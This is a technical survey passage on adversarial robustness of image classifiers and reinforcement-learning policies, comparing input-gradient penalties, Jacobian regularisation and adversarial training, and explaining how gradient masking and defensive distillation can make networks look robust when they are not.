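The linear approximation's error in the gap is easy to measure for a particular policy. At a state s, we compute the gap G for one rival action, and the gradient g of G, from the logits or Q-values. Under the linear approximation, the perturbation δ = −ε · sign(g) reduces the gap most. We clip s + δ to valid pixel values, update δ to match, and compare the predicted change g · δ with the actual change G(s + δ) − G(s). For each rival, this takes one gradient, plus one more pass through the network per budget ε.

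The table does this for the earlier three-action policy with 15x₁² added to z₂. The gap between the first two actions at (0, 0) is 0.6.

| ℓ∞ budget | Predicted change | Actual change | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | −0.0625 | −0.0648 | 1.04 |
| 0.025 | −0.125 | −0.134 | 1.08 |
| 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.288 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.65 | 1.30 |

The relative error doubles when the budget doubles, as expected for a function with constant curvature. An error of 15% at a budget of 0.05 therefore implies 30% at 0.1, which is enough to predict the switch of action already seen at that budget. Small budgets give less warning with a rectifier network, because its ratio can stay at exactly 1 until the perturbation crosses a crease between linear regions. The test should therefore extend to the full budget of interest. For an Atari policy facing changes of one grey level, budgets of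 a quarter, a half, one and two grey levels would be reasonable.

The acceptable error depends on how much of the gap the predicted change leaves. An error of 30% is harmless if the predicted change uses up only a tenth of the gap, but an error of 5% matters if it uses up 97%. The states should come from the policy's own games. Some of those games should be played under attack, because Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found different curvature at attacked observations.

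A ratio near 1 describes only one direction, so the check should also include multi-step PGD on the gap, with several random starts and the same budgets. If PGD lowers the gap by much more than ε‖g‖₁, the first-order radius is too large, even if the one-step prediction was accurate. This comparison matters most when the gradient is very small, because gradient masking can make a fragile policy look safe.

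## Does penalising input gradients make networks robust?

Training an image classifier to have small input gradients makes it harder to fool. In a 2024 test on ImageNet, this training reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the compute. Earlier results were much weaker, and the improvement seems to have come mostly from smoother activation functions rather than a better penalty.

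### Differentiating twice

Ordinary training uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. A gradient penalty adds a term such as ½‖∇ₓℓ‖², where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Reducing this term also requires the derivative of ∇ₓℓ with respect to each weight, which is a second derivative of the loss.

Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation uses two backward passes to train a network with a penalty on its input gradient. The first pass computes the input gradient. The second goes back through the first pass's calculations to find the slope of the penalty with respect to each weight. Suppose a model with one weight predicts wx and has the loss ½(wx − y)². Its input gradient is w(wx − y), and the penalty is half the square of that. At w = 2, x = 1 and y = 1, the slope with respect to w is 1 for the loss and 6 for the penalty, so gradient descent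 on either one lowers w.

The extra pass slows training. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba found that, for an image transformer, a training step with the penalty took 2.5 times as long as an ordinary one, and a step of adversarial training with three-step PGD took 3.9 times as long.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, avoided double backpropagation, which they considered impractical for large networks. They moved each image a distance h = 0.01 along the unit vector d that points up the gradient, and penalised

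((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

This approximates the squared length of the gradient. Training treats d as a constant, so it needs only two ordinary backward passes. The method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 networks. Because the step has a finite length, the estimate is larger when the loss curves upwards along d, so the method also penalises some curvature.

### Three gradients to penalise

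Researchers have penalised three different quantities under similar names:

- The loss gradient, ‖∇ₓℓ‖². Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed this for adversarial robustness in a 2018 paper.
- The full Jacobian of the logits, ‖J‖F². This is the penalty of Jakubovitz and Giryes.
- The differences between the logits' gradients, Σ‖∇z(a) − ∇z(b)‖² over all pairs of classes. This is the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which Hein and Andriushchenko introduced alongside their robustness guarantee.

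The loss gradient is a weighted sum of gap gradients, as in the Atari attacks of Huang and colleagues, and each rival's weight is its probability. The cross-Lipschitz penalty contains the same gap gradients without the weights, and also the differences between rivals' gradients.

The three quantities behave differently in the earlier three-action policy. The table gives their square roots at the state (0, 0), treating the first action as the correct label.

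| Scores | Loss gradient | Jacobian | Cross-Lipschitz | First-order ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.22 | 4.47 | 7.21 | 0.154 |
| 10x₁ added to all three | 2.22 | 16.7 | 7.21 | 0.154 |
| All three multiplied by 10 | 0.096 | 44.7 | 72.1 | 0.154 |

As before, neither change affects which action the policy chooses. In the second row, the shared trend changes only the Jacobian. In the third row, the Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz values rise tenfold, while the loss gradient falls by a factor of 23 because the policy has become more confident.

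A network can therefore reduce a loss-gradient penalty by becoming more confident, as with A2PD. In *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, Wu and Li (2024) favour the Jacobian for a similar reason, that a small loss has a small gradient even if the model's own gradient is large. The Jacobian penalty has the opposite weakness, since a network can reduce it by shrinking all its logits. The cross-entropy loss counteracts this because smaller logits mean less confident predictions.

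The full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. The cross-Lipschitz penalty needs only the same gradients, although Jakubovitz and Giryes counted it as needing more computation because K classes form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The sum of the squared differences between gradients over all pairs equals K‖J‖F² minus the squared length of the sum of all the logits' gradients. In the example this is 3 × 20 − 8 = 52, the square of 7.21.

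In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) use a random projection to estimate the Jacobian penalty with only one extra pass. They draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry for each of the K classes, combine the logits into the number v · z, and compute its input gradient. The squared length of that gradient, multiplied by K, equals ‖J‖F² on average. In the three-action example, a v that picks out the first, second or third score gives an estimate of 15, 6 or 39, and these average 20, which is exactly ‖J‖F².

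One random projection per image gives a noisy estimate of the penalty, but much of the noise averages out over a batch. With batches of 100 digits, networks trained with a single projection were almost identical to those trained with the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small digit classifier and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Hoffman and colleagues credit Varga and colleagues with the same idea two years earlier, in work on generalisation.

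### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss within the budget. The dual-norm formula for a gap applies to the loss as well:

max ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ₓℓ‖\*

To first order, then, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the gradient's dual norm, with weight ε.

The formula contains the unsquared norm, but many penalties use its square. Finlay and Oberman showed that the square appears when the perturbation has no fixed size limit and the attacker instead maximises the increase in loss minus a term that grows with the perturbation. If that term is t²/(2c) for a perturbation of size t, the linear estimate of the attacker's objective is t‖∇ₓℓ‖\* − t²/(2c). Its maximum is ½c‖∇ₓℓ‖\*², at t = c‖∇ₓℓ‖\*. If the loss has curvature of at most C, the same calculation gives an upper bound on the true maximum, with c/(1 − cC) in place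 of c, provided cC is less than 1.

Wu and Li connected the formula to the Jacobian. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, where the weights are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy, the vector of weights has an ℓ2 norm of at most √2. Under an ℓ2 budget, the first-order rise in the loss is therefore at most √2 · ε‖J‖F. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it is at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of all entries in J. These bounds can be loose. In the three-action example, the ℓ2 bound is 6.32ε, while the actual first-order rise is 2.22ε.

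If the attacker instead tries to change the whole logit vector as much as possible, the first-order limit is ε times an operator norm of J. Operator norms generalise the spectral norm by allowing any norm for the input change and any for the output change. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proved a formal connection between penalising operator norms and adversarial training in 2020. The title of the 2020 paper describes adversarial training as "a form of data-dependent operator norm regularization". The dependence on data makes sense because J differs from image to image.

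A gradient penalty is equivalent to adversarial training only while the linear approximation holds. The penalty depends on the slope of the loss at the clean image, whereas adversarial training uses the true loss at the perturbed one. FGSM training can therefore behave very differently from the ℓ1 penalty, although the two have the same first-order objective. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained their transformer on FGSM examples, it suffered catastrophic overfitting after epoch 43. By epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.8% under 100-step PGD. Training with the gradient penalty did not cause catastrophic overfitting.

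### Early results and weak comparisons

The first results for the Jacobian penalty looked strong. Jakubovitz and Giryes trained classifiers normally, then added the penalty in a second phase. On CIFAR-10, they measured the average DeepFool perturbation needed to change the label, relative to the length of the image. It was 1.21% for the unprotected network, 1.43% with the loss-gradient penalty, 2.08% with the cross-Lipschitz penalty and 3.42% with the Jacobian penalty. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 88.8% to 89.2%.

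Adversarial training reached only 1.23% in that comparison. Jakubovitz and Giryes used its early form, which adds perturbed images to the training set, and didn't test any network against PGD. In Hoffman and colleagues' tests on digits, the Jacobian penalty also beat adversarial training, this time under PGD and a Carlini–Wagner attack. But their adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, because they trained it on FGSM steps of at most 0.01, while their PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 0.125.

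Stronger comparisons found adversarial training more robust than gradient penalties, reversing earlier results. In *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory*, Le, Tariq and Woo (2023) trained the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10, once with a random-projection Jacobian penalty and once with PGD adversarial training. Under 20-step PGD, the penalised network was 22.7% accurate and the adversarially trained network was 46.7% accurate. Their accuracy on clean images was similar, at 85.0% and 86.5% respectively. The penalised network had smaller loss gradients even at attacked images, so gradient size alone cannot explain which network was more robust.

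Le and colleagues also combined the methods. They replaced the random vector v with the direction in which an attack moves the network's outputs, so that the penalty acts on the changes an attack causes. They also added a training term that pulls the outputs for attacked images towards those for clean ones. The combination scored 52.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 45.8% for PGD adversarial training. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, scored 52.1%, so it achieved most of that gain without a Jacobian penalty.

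Researchers also distrusted gradient penalties because several defences built on small gradients had turned out only to hide useful gradients from the attacker. Finlay and Oberman wrote that the research community had come to treat such methods with "a healthy dose of skepticism".

### Finlay and Oberman's bounds and tests

Finlay and Oberman responded with a bound that doesn't treat the truncation error as zero. They used a loss equal to the smallest gap with its sign reversed, so that the image is misclassified when the loss rises above zero. Let G be that gap, let ∇G be its gradient, and let ω(ε) be the largest truncation error at any image for perturbations up to size ε. No perturbation of size ε can change the label if

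G − ω(ε) ≥ ε‖∇G‖\*

This resembles the curvature certificate of Entesari and colleagues, with ω(ε) in place of ½Kε². It also applies to rectifier networks, which have no finite K.

For a real network, ω(ε) can only be estimated. Finlay and Oberman sampled truncation errors over many images and fitted a statistical distribution to the largest ones, so the resulting bound is not guaranteed to hold. For one CIFAR-10 network trained with a gradient penalty, the bound implied an error rate of at most 55.3% under perturbations of eight grey levels, but attacks produced an error rate of 58.7%.

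They attacked 1,000 images with four methods, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The table gives their CIFAR-10 error rates, so lower is better. The penalty is the squared ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, which is the dual choice for ℓ∞ attacks.

| Training | Clean | 2 grey levels | 8 grey levels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
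| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 hours |
| Gradient penalty | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, 2 grey levels | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, 8 grey levels | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 hours |

The penalty clearly made the network more robust, and training with it took less than half as long as adversarial training. The network adversarially trained at two grey levels had fewer errors than the penalised one in every column, though Finlay and Oberman called the two methods comparable. Against attacks of eight grey levels, the network adversarially trained at that size had an error rate almost 13 points lower than the penalised network's.

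Their larger contribution was to apply the penalty to ImageNet. Multi-step adversarial training took days on ImageNet at the time, and they lacked the computing resources to run it for comparison. Training a ResNet-50 on four consumer graphics cards took 34 hours with the penalty and 20 hours without it. They counted an error when the correct label was missing from the network's top five. Against attacks that changed each pixel by up to two grey levels, the penalty cut the error rate from 90.2% to 52.8%. At eight grey levels, it only cut the rate from 98.9% to 95.9%. They used an ℓ2 penalty against ℓ∞ attacks, which may have made these results worse.

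### A transformer on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the plain loss-gradient penalty five years later with a newer network and a better training recipe. Their network was a base-size Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 100 epochs, about a week on eight graphics cards, to minimise

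0.8 · ℓ + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓℓ‖₁

Here ε is four grey levels, and dividing it by σ = 0.225 converts it to the scale of the network's normalised inputs. Apart from the factor ε/σ, the first-order equivalence with adversarial training would give ℓ and the penalty equal coefficients, but this objective gives the penalty 1.5 times the coefficient of ℓ.

The table compares the result with that of a leading adversarial training recipe, which also started from a trained network. Accuracy under attack is measured with AutoAttack.

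| Training | Clean | 1 grey level | 2 grey levels | 4 grey levels | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 s |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 s |
| Adversarial, 3-step PGD | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 s |

At a perturbation of one grey level, the penalised network's accuracy was within half a percentage point of the adversarially trained network's, even though it never trained on perturbed images. This comparison slightly favours the penalty, because adversarial training with a smaller perturbation budget might have done better at one grey level. Under 100-step PGD, the two networks' accuracies differed by less than ten points at every budget up to 32 grey levels. Increasing the penalty further raised accuracy at four grey levels to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

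The robustness doesn't appear to come from hidden gradients. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and doubling the number of steps in its other attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. Perturbations made for the adversarially trained network also did less damage to the penalised network than perturbations made with its own gradients.

The method also did fairly well on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of eight grey levels, a small residual network had 39.6% accuracy when trained with the penalty and 42.1% with three-step adversarial training. The penalised network was eight points more accurate on clean images. But these were poor results for adversarial training, which scored higher on both measures in the comparison by Abad Rocamora and colleagues.

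### Why rectifiers cause trouble

The penalty had changed little since the 1990s, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues looked for the difference in the network. Swin Transformers use smooth activation functions, while most earlier experiments had used rectifiers. To test whether this mattered, they took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its rectifiers with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions that look like a rectifier with a rounded corner. Replacing the rectifiers cut accuracy to zero, so they briefly retrained each version, including the original, before applying the two defences for 50 epochs.

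| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean / attacked | Adversarial training: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | 16.9% / 6.8% | 59.5% / 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% / 30.0% | 59.3% / 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% / 30.6% | 60.6% / 33.4% |

Smooth activations raised accuracy under AutoAttack by more than 23 points in networks trained with the gradient penalty, but by only one or two points in adversarially trained networks. On an ordinary convolutional network with smooth activations, the penalty came within three points of adversarial training, so its earlier success didn't depend on using a transformer.

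A single unit shows what probably goes wrong. The output max(0, wx + b) has slope w when wx + b is positive and slope 0 when it is negative. If wx + b = 0.1, lowering b by slightly more than 0.1 would make the slope 0. But the slope doesn't depend on b until the unit switches off, so the penalty's gradient with respect to b is zero and doesn't push b down. Training can reduce the penalty only by shrinking w, which also weakens the unit's useful response. With a smooth activation, the slope changes gradually as b changes, so training can reduce the penalty by adjusting both w and b.

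This fits the sharp fall in the rectifier network's clean accuracy, but the experiment used only one penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might have worked better for that network. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks also used rectifiers, yet they became much more robust. The finite step in their method may have helped, because the loss at the end of the step depends on any units that switch on or off along the way.

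Even smooth networks failed to train at the necessary penalty strength without a low initial learning rate and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's updates separately. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the earlier failures.

### How smooth should an activation be?

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the smoothness of the activation function in adversarially trained CIFAR classifiers. One function they used was x/(1 + exp(−αx)), which is SiLU when α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. Its second derivative is largest at zero, where it equals α/2. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when this maximum was between 4 and 10. The same range was best for two network designs, two datasets and three versions of adversarial training.

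The maximum second derivative is 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GELU, so the best activation has a curvature between those of the common smooth functions and the rectifier. Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, which makes the exact range uncertain.

They suggest that too little curvature limits what a network can express, while too much makes the loss change sharply as the weights change. The first explanation is doubtful, because networks with different values of α can express exactly the same functions. The function with α = 10 is the SiLU function with its input multiplied by 10 and its output divided by 10, so rescaling the weights and biases turns a network with one value of α into an equivalent network with another. The difference must therefore arise during training.

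Yu and colleagues didn't test gradient penalties, and they measured curvature with respect to the weights, not the pixels. The best α for a gradient penalty could be lower, since rectifiers hurt gradient penalties far more than they hurt adversarial training.

### The slope away from the image

The remaining gap in robustness between penalised and adversarially trained networks is hard to detect at clean images. In the Swin experiments, the average length of the loss gradient was 0.31 for both networks, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. Their average curvature was similar, at 0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one.

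Close to the clean image, the penalised network had a lower loss than the adversarially trained network. Further along the path to the attacked image, its gradient and curvature grew faster, and its loss became the higher of the two. One would expect this from a penalty that acts only at the clean image.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried applying the penalty at other points. Ten more epochs of training with the penalty at randomly perturbed images raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.7% to 52.0%. Training the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty at adversarial images raised its accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5%. Both gains are small and could partly come from the extra training.

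The pattern of the gradient seems to matter as well as its size. In robust networks, the gradient tends to be largest along the edges of objects, whereas in ordinary networks it tends to be largest in flat areas of the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin Transformer to align the gradients of likely classes' logits with a map of the image's edges. The alignment term depends only on the gradients' direction, so it doesn't directly penalise large gradients. The network still reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at four grey levels and 76.8% on clean images. Aligning the loss gradient instead didn't work, so the result may depend on the details of the method.

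### Theory and new norms since 2024

Adversarial training still outperforms gradient penalties. The 56.1% in the Swin comparison came from a base-size network, and a larger Swin Transformer had already reached 59.6% with the same training recipe. These results date from 2024 and may understate the best current defences. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues still called adversarial training "one of the most effective defense strategies". Recent work on gradient penalties has focused on why they work and which norm to use.

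Wu and Li studied whether a small Jacobian on the training images leads to robustness on new ones. They proved upper bounds on the difference between training and test loss that shrink with the Jacobian norms. They also trained small digit classifiers on 1,000 images. Adding an ℓ1 Jacobian penalty raised test accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 from 70.3% to 88.7%, and clean accuracy from 89.5% to 92.8%. It reduced the sum of the Jacobian's absolute entries from 2,289 to 77.

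The experiment supports the direction of the theory much better than its numbers. Putting the classifier's roughly 110,000 weights, the 1,000 images and the Jacobian norm of 77 into the theorem gives a limit above 10,000, which is useless for a loss that is usually below 10. One step of the proof also has a problem. It assumes that a rectifier network's Jacobian norm changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights, but the norm can jump when a small change in the weights switches a unit on or off.

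Tsyganov and colleagues proposed penalising only the pixel with the most influence on the logits. Each column of J contains one pixel's effect on all the logits, and their penalty is the squared length of the longest column. In the three-action example, the columns (2, −1, −3) and (−1, 1, 2) have lengths 3.74 and 2.45, so the penalty acts on the first input. They call the length of the longest column the two-to-infinity norm because they write the Jacobian with pixels as rows.

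Finding the longest column without computing all of J is difficult. Tsyganov and colleagues showed that an existing iterative method can converge to the wrong answer almost 30% of the time, even for a 2×2 matrix. Their own method uses products of J with random vectors to estimate the length of every column, picks the column with the largest estimate, then computes that column's length exactly. Each penalty update takes five products with J or its transpose, but updating only once every 50 training steps still improved clean accuracy and added almost no training time.

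The table shows accuracy under two-step PGD with a budget of two grey levels. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with low-resolution images.

| Penalty | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 20.2% |
| Frobenius norm | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Longest column | 14.5% | 23.4% |

The new penalty did best, but the gains are only about three points against a weak attack, and the comparison doesn't include adversarial training. The norm also doesn't match the attack. To first order, the longest column limits how far an attacker with an ℓ1 budget can move the logits, because that attacker would put the whole budget into one pixel. PGD here had an ℓ∞ budget and could change every pixel at once. The penalty may therefore work better against sparse attacks, but Tsyganov and colleagues didn't test those on their image classifiers.

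## When does a small gradient hide a weakness?

A network's loss gradient can be small because only a large perturbation would change its top action. It can also be small because the network gives that action a probability near 1, because some of its units are inactive, or because the computer has rounded a tiny number to zero. In the last three cases, a small perturbation can still change the action, but an attack that follows the gradient may miss it. Researchers call this gradient masking.

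### Confidence shrinks the loss gradient

With only the first two actions of the three-action example, the scores at (0, 0) are 1 and 0.4. The gap between them is 0.6, and the gradient of the gap is (3, −2). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gap's gradient multiplied by −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first action. This factor approaches zero as p approaches 1.

| Scores multiplied by | p | ℓ1 norm of the gap's gradient | ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient | ℓ∞ radius |
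|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.646 | 5 | 1.77 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1 − 9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 500 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.12 |

As before, multiplying the scores by ten leaves the radius unchanged, but it cuts the loss gradient by a factor of 14. Anyone who judged the policy by its loss gradient would therefore think it had become much safer. (The two values of 0.12 in the second row match by coincidence.)

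In exact arithmetic, a small gradient wouldn't stop FGSM, which uses only the gradient's signs. But a 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds the last probability in the table to exactly 1 and the loss to 0. With still larger gaps, the whole gradient rounds to zero, and FGSM has no direction in which to change the input.

Confidence can also direct the attack toward a rival action that isn't the closest. With all three actions, the loss gradient gives the runner-up 57% of the weight on rivals at the original scale and 95% after multiplying by ten. The third-placed action is closer, at a distance of 0.1125 against 0.12 for the runner-up. The same perturbation is worst for both rivals here, so the attack is no less effective, but in a larger network it could miss the easier target.

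Huang and colleagues' Atari attack passes Q-values through a softmax, which can saturate in the same way. In a game with large rewards, the gaps between Q-values may be large enough to make the loss gradient vanish.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of saturation began as a defence. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reasoned in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) that large gradients make attacks easier, so a defender should shrink them. They trained a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" T before the softmax, then trained a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, to match the first one's probabilities. They set T back to 1 when using the second network.

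The defence appeared to work well. The success rate of an attack that changes a few influential pixels fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed why defensive distillation can shrink gradients without making a network robust. Training divides the logits by a temperature T, so a network trained at T = 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. When T is set back to 1, these larger logits saturate the softmax, and its gradients nearly vanish. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again during the attack and made two smaller changes. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of digits, compared with 86%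 against an ordinary network.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the same researchers attacked the gap between logits instead of the loss. This attack succeeded every time against distilled networks on both datasets. Raising T from 1 to 100 cut the older attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%, but T had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the perturbations the new attack needed.

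The loss gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times larger. Along the same path, the target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. A first-order expansion of the logits would therefore have estimated the distance to the adversarial example reasonably well, while an expansion of the loss would have been useless.

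Distillation may have given some real protection. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to reach a randomly chosen label rose from 0.33 to 0.60. FGSM also kept failing after the attackers divided the logits by T, which Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain. But the protection was far weaker than the first results had suggested. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant.

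A2PD also rewards a confident student and shrinks its loss gradient, and its published tests used only attacks that follow the student's own gradients.

### Gradients that are missing, random or flat

Saturation is only one cause of masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, all of which claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on unusable gradients, which had three causes:

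- Some defences included a step with no useful derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image. The attackers ran the real filter forwards but used a smooth substitute to compute the gradient.
- Some added randomness, so that each gradient pointed somewhere different. The attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws.
- Some ran a long chain of computations through which gradients vanished or exploded. The attackers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables to avoid the chain.

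These methods broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The two defences without the problem both used adversarial training. The stronger one, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to eight grey levels.

Masking can also arise without any unusual component. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, adversarially trained a digit classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its first layer learned to ignore any pixel value below about 0.3. This does protect against ℓ∞ attacks within that budget, because most pixels in these images are black and the attack can't push them past the threshold. An ℓ2 attacker can brighten a few pixels well past 0.3, but the gradient at a black pixel is exactly zero, so it doesn't show which ones to change. When Tramèr and Boneh trained on gradient-based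 attacks in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms together, the network still learned these thresholds. Its accuracy was only 52% once they added gradient-free attacks. Many Atari screens are also mostly black, so policies could plausibly learn similar thresholds.

A masked gradient is not always small. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along the gradient direction and found that in masked networks it rose sharply near the image and then fell. One network trained on FGSM steps of 16 grey levels had 71.0% accuracy on clean images, 88.5% under FGSM and 0% under PGD. This is the catastrophic overfitting described earlier, and checking for a low gradient norm would not have revealed it.

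### Zero loss in ordinary networks

Gradient masking can occur even in networks with no defence. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that attacks on ordinary classifiers often failed on images whose loss was below 10⁻⁸. They repeated the failed attacks using the loss for the second most likely class instead of the correct one. This loss is large when the network is confident, so its gradient doesn't vanish. Dividing the logits by a constant also helped, but usually less.

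The table shows accuracy before and after this correction, under attacks of up to four grey levels. The uncorrected attacks had as many random starts as the corrected ones had attempts in total.

| Network | FGSM before | FGSM after | PGD before | PGD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 28.66% | 9.93% | 6.26% | 0.10% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 21.90% | 11.34% | 0.02% | 0% |
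| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 11.32% | 7.44% | 7.94% | 4.10% |
| Wide residual network, TinyImageNet | 19.78% | 3.36% | 2.02% | 0.40% |

The PGD errors are only a few points, but they can reverse a comparison between networks. Under an ℓ2 attack, a network 16 times wider than another appeared to be 10.14 points more robust. Correcting for zero loss and for the creases in the network reduced the difference to 0.41 points. Pruning most of a large network's weights appeared to lower its robust accuracy by more than 25 points because the unpruned network was more confident, but the corrected drop was less than one point.

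Gradient penalties did well in this test. With both corrections, the PGD accuracy of a network trained with a loss-gradient penalty changed only from 12.80% to 12.79%, whereas limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix gave 7.50% before correction and 2.25% after. The gradient-penalty result agrees with Finlay and Oberman's results, which included an attack that used no gradients. Gomes's results for the Jacobian penalty are slightly less favourable. At eight grey levels, the most strongly penalised network had 18.5% accuracy under FGSM, 13.0% under PGD and 10.0% under AutoAttack, so the weaker attacks overstated its robustness, but some remained under AutoAttack.

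### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026) shows how misleading a PGD result can be for networks trained with a reinforcement-learning objective. Zou, Zhao and colleagues trained image classifiers as policies that make a single decision, where the observation is an image, the action is a label, and the reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. During training, the network picked a label uniformly at random half the time and otherwise sampled one from its own probabilities. Each update made rewarded labels more likely.

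They compared these networks with supervised ones of the same design, and trained both kinds on FGSM examples of three grey levels. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a six-layer convolutional network. APGD and Square Attack are both part of AutoAttack. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and Square Attack changes random squares of the image without using gradients.

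| Test | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, adversarial training | Reinforcement learning, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% | 88.5% | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget of 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 8 grey levels | 13.4% | 15.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% |
| AutoAttack: APGD on the loss | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
| AutoAttack: Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
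| Perturbations made on the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |

Without adversarial training, reinforcement learning gave a large advantage only under ℓ2 PGD, where the reinforcement-learning network was eleven times as accurate as the supervised one. Its loss gradient was only 10% shorter on average (1.95 versus 2.16), which is too small a difference to explain the gap in accuracy.

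Zou and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to unstable gradient directions. They argue that random label choices make training noisier, which flattens the loss and leaves gradients that change direction over short distances. The cosine between successive PGD gradients was about 0.8 on the supervised network but about −0.2 on the reinforcement-learning network, where successive steps therefore partly undid each other. The reinforcement-learning network's gradients were also about one-sixth as long. The attack took 250 steps of length 0.3. Steps in one direction would reach the perturbation budget of 7 in about 24 steps, whereas 250 steps at right angles to each other would end about 4.7 from the starting point, and steps that partly reverse each other would end closer still.

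They also prove that the correct label's lead over its rivals can fall by no more than a Lipschitz constant times the distance PGD travels. But this bound covers only the perturbations PGD reaches, and PGD may miss harmful ones.

Such perturbations certainly existed here. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so changing each by up to eight grey levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. ℓ∞ PGD with this eight-level limit reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 15.8%. ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 2 could have used any of these perturbations, but it reduced accuracy only to 69.1%. The ℓ2 attack therefore missed harmful perturbations for at least 53% of the images.

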